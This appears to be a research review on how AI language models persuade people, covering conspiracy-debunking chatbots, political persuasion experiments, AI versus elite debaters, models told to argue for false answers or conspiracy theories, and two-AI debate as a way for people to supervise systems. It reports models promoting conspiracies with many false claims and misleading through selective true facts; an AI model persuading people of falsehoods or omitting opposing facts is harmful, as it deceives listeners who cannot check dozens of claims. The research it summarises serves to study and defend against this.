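| People know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People think of the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The sentence people rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
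| People rate their belief before describing their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| **Second study** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| AI sends one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

In the first study, only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the standard conversation. In another version, the sentence people rated stated only the theory and left out their own evidence for it. Belief fell just as much in that version, so people were doing more than conceding a detail. Dana would be conceding only a detail if she lowered her rating of "NASA faked the landings, as the fluttering flag shows" because she had given up on the flag, but still believed the theory as much as before.

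These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so friendliness or length could still make a modest difference.

The version without evidence also differed in how the AI argued. The AI still told people their theory was false, but it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Instead, it used stories and appeals to feeling. In 91 percent of its first messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Some participants may have found this irritating, which would make the evidence look more important than it was.

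In a further analysis, belief fell more when the AI's first message relied more on evidence and rebuttal, or on sources and experts. Rapport and storytelling had no clear connection with the size of the fall. This analysis supports the importance of evidence less strongly than the experimental comparison does, because the researchers did not control how much evidence each person received within a version, and a language model rated the messages.

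People may have given in partly because of the number of claims. The standard conversations contained about 26 claims of all kinds, and the shorter ones about 18. The shorter conversations worked at least as well, so the number of claims is not the whole explanation. But even 18 claims are far more than most people could check in a few minutes.

Evidence seems to matter in politics too. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2025), in which AI canvassers in that year's Canadian national election and Polish presidential election became far less persuasive when they could not use factual claims. This extends the result to a judgmental task, since nobody can prove to a voter which candidate is best. But a voter who weighs the evidence sensibly may still end up with a one-sided view if the canvasser chooses facts that favour one candidate.

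People can also lose confidence in a conspiracy theory without hearing new facts. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that prompts people to reflect on the uncertainties in their conspiracy beliefs. People who used it were less convinced afterwards. This is compatible with weighing reasons, because people who notice that their own evidence is weak have also evaluated an argument.

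### How much does the conversation add?

In the studies by Claidière and colleagues, discussion spread the right answer much further than print did. But in *Just the Facts*, a single message from the AI had about 79 percent of the effect of the full conversation, and the difference could be due to chance.

One explanation is that participants had already written down their reasons, so even a single message could answer them. Dana had mentioned the flag before the AI replied. A leaflet about the moon landings might cover shadows and radiation but not the flag.

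*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* gives some support to this explanation. Its experiment involved 789 Americans with conspiratorial views in the days after someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Those who discussed their theory with a language model ended up believing it less than those who read a fact sheet or talked about something irrelevant. The fact sheet contained 15 cited pieces of information, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of tailoring from that of conversation. Doing so would require giving some people a tailored message and others a general one of the same length and quality.

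### Changing the speaker

People might accept evidence from an AI because they think machines are neutral or know everything. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. The 955 participants each described either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject, and a language model argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a conversational, human-like tone.

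Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief fell by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and 6 for the other beliefs. In the expert condition, 45 percent of participants later described the speaker as human, and 21 percent mentioned that it might have been an AI. The label therefore did not convince everyone, which would have made any effect of the speaker harder to detect.

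A more serious limitation is that people might trust the experiment's two speakers equally. They could defer to an expert as readily as to a machine, in which case belief would fall by the same amount under both labels. The result is evidence against a special deference to machines but not against deference in general. A stricter test would use a speaker whom people distrust.

Some studies have found that the speaker does matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a model was less successful at correcting misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. People given the stronger of two treatments also rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that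 chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI", which suggests that the AI label can make them less persuasive.

Trust in AI makes a moderate difference too. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people, who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before the conversation. For each extra point of trust, belief fell by about 2 points more. Even among people with fairly low trust, belief fell by nearly 11 points more than in the control group.

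Some dependence on the speaker is sensible, though. Just as Andy had to trust Barbara about Steve's visits to New York, Dana has to trust the model's claim that the flag had a rod, although she can see for herself how a rod would hold it out. If she had good reason to think the model biased, she would be right to give its claims less weight. We should therefore expect a careful listener to care somewhat about who is speaking and also to respond to the evidence, which is roughly what the experiments found.

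### True beliefs and false ones

A person who weighs reasons should be harder to talk out of a true belief than a false one, because there is less good evidence against it. The 2024 experiments provide a small test because some participants named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of mind-control experiments. The AI did not reduce belief in these conspiracies; belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, though this could easily be due to chance.

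Only 1.2 percent of participants, roughly 25 people across both groups, named a true conspiracy. The margin of error for the effect on them runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The difference between true and false theories was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence because it rests on so few cases. We also need to know what the AI wrote to these people. If it argued against MK Ultra and they saw that its arguments were weak, they weighed its reasons. If it said that MK Ultra was real, they had no bad argument to reject.

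Costello and colleagues also hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from a sample of the AI's conversations. The fact-checker rated 127 as true and one as misleading, so participants had hardly any false claims to detect. Costello and colleagues call it a key open question whether AI persuades people of true claims more easily than false ones.

### Does the change last and spread?

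The changes lasted. In the first of the 2024 experiments, the researchers contacted participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. About 14 percent did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the treatment group would still have been about 13 points below the control group.

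Psychologists often find that people keep an opinion longer when they thought through the arguments for it than when they responded to a superficial cue. The persistence therefore fits the idea that participants weighed the evidence, but it isn't proof, because people can also keep a belief for years after accepting it from a teacher without question.

The conversations also affected beliefs that nobody had discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after. Average belief fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. For theories that participants had believed at the start, it fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. A difference of 5.3 points remained after two months.

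This could happen if people learned an argument that applies to many theories, such as the difficulty of keeping a secret among thousands of people. Or they might have become more suspicious of conspiracy theories in general, without considering whether the argument applied to each one. The same doubt arose about the groups that discussed false news. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether an argument about secrecy weakens belief in theories that need thousands of conspirators more than it weakens belief in theories that need only two or three.

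The study of unfolding conspiracies returned to its participants after a second attempt on Trump's life. New Atlas reports that the research, which also covered the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, suggests that one conversation could make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events. Because the facts of a new event are different, people must have carried over something more general, though it could again be either a useful argument or a habit of suspicion.

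### Do people push back?

In the first study in *Just the Facts*, participants explained afterwards why they had or had not found the AI persuasive. Most of those who had become less sure of their theory cited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer cited its trustworthiness or expertise. A listener who weighs reasons should also sometimes reject them, and participants whose confidence had not changed complained of too little depth or evidence. Some of them thought the AI was biased.

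People who criticised the AI also tended to change their beliefs less. Among participants whose belief fell by 20 points or less, 22 percent included a criticism in their explanation, compared with 6 percent of those whose belief fell further. They may have resisted the arguments because they found faults in them, or they may have found the faults afterwards to justify their ratings. People readily justify what they have already done, and participants wrote their explanations after changing or keeping their ratings. The questions also explicitly asked for something persuasive or unpersuasive.

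Costello and colleagues reanalyzed data from 2024 on actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to revise one's beliefs in line with evidence. The effect was about 4 points larger for people who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure. In the newer data, people who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak changed their beliefs less than others did. Both results are consistent with people weighing the evidence. However, participants completed the open-mindedness questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds.

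People may treat an AI a little differently from a human opponent. Dolan reports that participants who thought they were talking to an AI used slightly simpler and less varied language, but the structure and logic of their arguments did not change significantly.

A more direct approach would be to read what people write to the AI before they rate their belief again. Researchers could count how often each person disputes a claim, asks for a source or looks something up, then see whether that predicts a smaller change in belief. The result would need careful interpretation, because people who are more attached to a theory may both object more and change less. Assigning some people at random to check the AI's claims before they answer would show whether checking itself affects how much they change their belief.

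### Apparent reasons and good ones

The strongest evidence that people respond to an AI's reasons comes from studies in which researchers removed those reasons. The changes in belief also last and spread to other beliefs, and the speaker's identity seems to have only a limited effect. Together, these results make it unlikely that people are merely deferring to a machine. Researchers have barely tested whether true claims have an advantage over false ones.

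That gap matters because an invented argument about the moon landings can be as specific as a good one, answer the doubts a person has raised, and cite a source. If the Apollo flag had had no rod, the model could still have generated the claim that it did. The claim would have explained the photographs just as well, and Dana could have followed the reasoning perfectly and reached a false conclusion.

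Readers could check the printed arguments about the bat and ball using only what was on the page, but Dana would have to look up the design of the flag and then each of the other two dozen claims in a typical conversation. In a conversation of about eight minutes, as in the 2024 experiments, she would receive a new claim roughly every 20 seconds.

An experiment could separate the two kinds of sensitivity by giving people arguments that are equally specific, relevant and well written but differ in whether their facts are true. A second version could keep all the facts true and vary whether they support the conclusion. People should find the second version easier, because they can judge for themselves whether a rod would explain a fluttering flag but need outside knowledge to know whether the rod existed.

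## Can AI argument exploit the way people judge arguments?

When Sarah and Martin argued about where to rent an apartment, the situation made it fairly easy for Sarah to judge what Martin said. She could check how long his commute would be. If she caught him lying, he would face consequences, because he has to live with her. She could object whenever something seemed wrong, and she could think of arguments about as quickly as he could.

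Dana has few of these advantages when she discusses the moon landings with a language model. She can't check two dozen claims in eight minutes. Being caught in a falsehood has no consequences for the model, although the company behind it may lose a customer. Nobody else is there to argue the other side, so she has to raise every objection herself. The model can also write a page in the time she needs to write a sentence.

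This does little harm if the model's claims are true, and nearly all the claims checked in the 2024 conversations about conspiracy theories were true. It matters more when whoever controls the model wants to persuade people and doesn't much care about accuracy.

### More claims, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared people's opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

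Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values moved opinion less than the plain instruction to be persuasive, and giving the models personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many checkable claims the models made. Across the different instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Across everything they varied, the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion. They changed the models' instructions and training, not the number of claims alone, so other features of the conversations with more claims may also have contributed.

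An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with professionals' ratings, judged 81 percent of the claims accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to focus on facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

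The false claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But models that made more false claims were also no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

### AI against expert persuaders

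*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who are good at finding arguments. Both tried to change participants' views on ten British policy questions, and participants weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the questions, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. Other persuaders came from a firm of professional canvassers or had finished in roughly the top tenth of an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 contestants.

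| Persuaders | Change in listeners' opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament contestants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more claims afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

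The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI roughly match the debaters' message length and reply speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This is better evidence than the 2025 correlations that the AI wins by saying more, although the researchers changed speed, length and number of claims together.

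Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, people could still be weighing the reasons. But people may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without considering the claims themselves.

It would be a mistake to be persuaded by the length of an AI's list of arguments if the AI could write an equally long list for the other side. If an AI can find 37 points in favour of a policy whether the policy is good or bad, the length of the list has a Bayesian strength of one and should not change anyone's mind. Individual points may still deserve some weight.

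Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The AI was also better at persuading people to donate in a further experiment, where listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

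Most of the change in political opinion faded, however. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The experiments also covered only text conversations between strangers, and a friend or a doctor might do better against an AI, especially in person.

### Arguing for falsehoods

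If people can tell good arguments from bad ones, it should be harder for an AI to persuade them of a false conclusion than a true one. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* with a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a human or with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on a random half of the questions and the wrong answer on the rest. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for succeeding.

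People who took a quiz alone got 70 percent right. Scores were 82 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, with scores of 78 percent when they argued for the right answer and 62 percent when they argued for the wrong one.

Claude's false arguments changed the score by more points than its true ones, but the score had more room to fall than to rise, so odds give a fairer comparison. People working alone had odds of about 2.4 to 1 of being right. Claude's true arguments roughly doubled these odds and its false ones roughly halved them, so by this rough measure both were about equally strong. In a second study, the model DeepSeek v3 changed the odds more when it argued for wrong answers than for right ones.

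In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on conspiracy theories. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In the first study, belief started at 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it had about as much room to rise as to fall.

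| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Almost all of the theories were false, yet the models were about as good at promoting them as at refuting them. This was true of standard GPT-4o even though 23 percent of its main claims for the theories were false, compared with 5 percent of its main claims against them. Listeners who noticed the false claims should have found its case for the theories weaker.

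There were some signs that the AI was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In the first study, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favor. Most people who became less doubtful of the theory moved less than that.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the AI had argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI had argued for the theory, the proportion rose by less than 9 points with every model. People may be more cautious about posting than they are in a private chat because they may have to defend a false claim to people who know them.

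### Two AIs instead of one

AI safety researchers have proposed debate between two AIs as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person who doesn't know the answer decides which is right. Each AI could point out false claims and missing facts in the other's argument that the person overlooks. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

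In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the AIs could read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about Covid, and recruited equal numbers with mainstream and sceptical views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked questions about little-known developments in science and technology.

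| Study | Correct with one adviser | Correct with two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78%, compared with 60% unaided | 88%, compared with 60% unaided |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60%, down from 61% before | 70%, up from 63% before |
| Carro and colleagues | 49%, down from 51% before | 58%, up from 41% before |

Debate did better in all three studies, but the newest result, from Carro and colleagues, is less impressive than it looks. People in the debate condition started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some would probably have improved just by answering again, and their final score was not far above chance. Debate also gave no consistent benefit in that study when weaker AI models acted as judges.

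The results for single advisers test how well people judge arguments. Someone who accepted good arguments and rejected bad ones would gain from an adviser who was right half the time. But the advisers in the two newer studies did not help, and neither did Claude in the quiz. People who talked to Claude got an average of 69 percent right across its true and false arguments, about the same as those who worked alone.

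Rahman and colleagues found that people who had been wrong switched 75 percent of the time when the adviser was right, while people who had been right switched 51 percent of the time when the adviser was wrong. People resisted false arguments better than true ones, perhaps because those who started with the right answer knew more about the subject. But they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so the adviser caused about 71 new mistakes and corrected about 62.

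The single advisers in the 2024 study helped the judges a good deal, probably because some of what they said was reliable. A program marked every quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. The judges also knew nothing about the stories, so almost any real quotation was useful. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, an AI defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

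They also found that, with AI models as judges, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. If human judges respond the same way, adding an opponent will become more important as AI systems become more persuasive. But the opponent has to argue well. When people misjudged a debate in this study, the most common reason was that the AI defending the right answer had argued badly.

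### Warnings, corrections and other people

Warnings seem to do little to protect people. The quiz-takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its advice "may or may not be helpful", yet Claude misled many of them. Everyone with an adviser got this warning, so the study can't rule out that it helped somewhat. Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't tell the listener which claims are false, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

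Catching the AI in a mistake has more effect. When quiz-takers remained at least 80 percent confident in a right answer that Claude had argued against, the rate at which they followed its later advice fell from 73 to 61 percent. They showed no such change with human persuaders. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude's false arguments became less effective over the ten questions, while its true ones showed no clear decline. People can therefore respond to an AI's errors by following its advice less, but only if they can already answer some of the questions.

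Corrections can work very well. After a model had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, then used another AI to rebut its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19 points, to 6 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" from planes to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10 after the correction.

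But these corrections came immediately and answered the particular falsehoods each person had heard. Outside an experiment, someone would have to notice the falsehoods and reach the people who heard them. The correction was also a conversation with a persuasive AI, so part of the fall may have come from people agreeing with whichever AI they talked to last.

It may be easier to prevent the false claims. The researchers also told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Belief then rose by 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, less than half as much as before, but still fell by 11 points when it argued against one. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude,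 Gemini and Grok mostly promoted the theories as instructed, and between 41 and 89 percent of their supporting claims were false.

There is less evidence about discussing an AI's arguments with other people. Discussion helped students recognise false news, but those students hadn't first heard arguments from the same persuasive AI. Carro and colleagues tried different ways of combining the judgments of several people, and a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. A vote may help less when everyone has heard the same false claim.

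### Are people judging badly or getting bad evidence?

One reading of these experiments is that AI exploits a weakness in how people judge arguments. People seem to respond more to the number of claims than to their accuracy, and they feel well informed whether the claims are true or false. An AI can produce a long list of claims for any conclusion.

The other reading is that people judge arguments reasonably well and the AI gives them bad evidence. Participants would have been right to take the chemtrail theory more seriously if the evidence had been genuine. They changed their minds again when they learned that the claims were false, and quiz-takers trusted Claude less after catching it out. On this reading, the remedy is to make AI systems more truthful.

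An AI can also mislead people with true statements, by leaving out the facts on the other side. Costello and colleagues looked separately at conversations in which the AI promoted a theory, focusing on the quarter where its claims were most accurate. Belief in the theory still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two studies and by 5 points in the third.

A listener can weigh each of these statements correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. To avoid this, she has to remember that the AI chose what to tell her and ask what it might have left out. The results suggest that people don't do this enough, which supports the first reading even when every claim is true. An opponent can supply the missing facts, so debate may help where checking each claim would not.

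Human persuaders also choose their facts, and those who made more claims were more persuasive too. The weakness therefore isn't specific to AI, but an AI can exploit it more because it can present far more claims. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI made about eight times as many claims per conversation as even the coached debaters.
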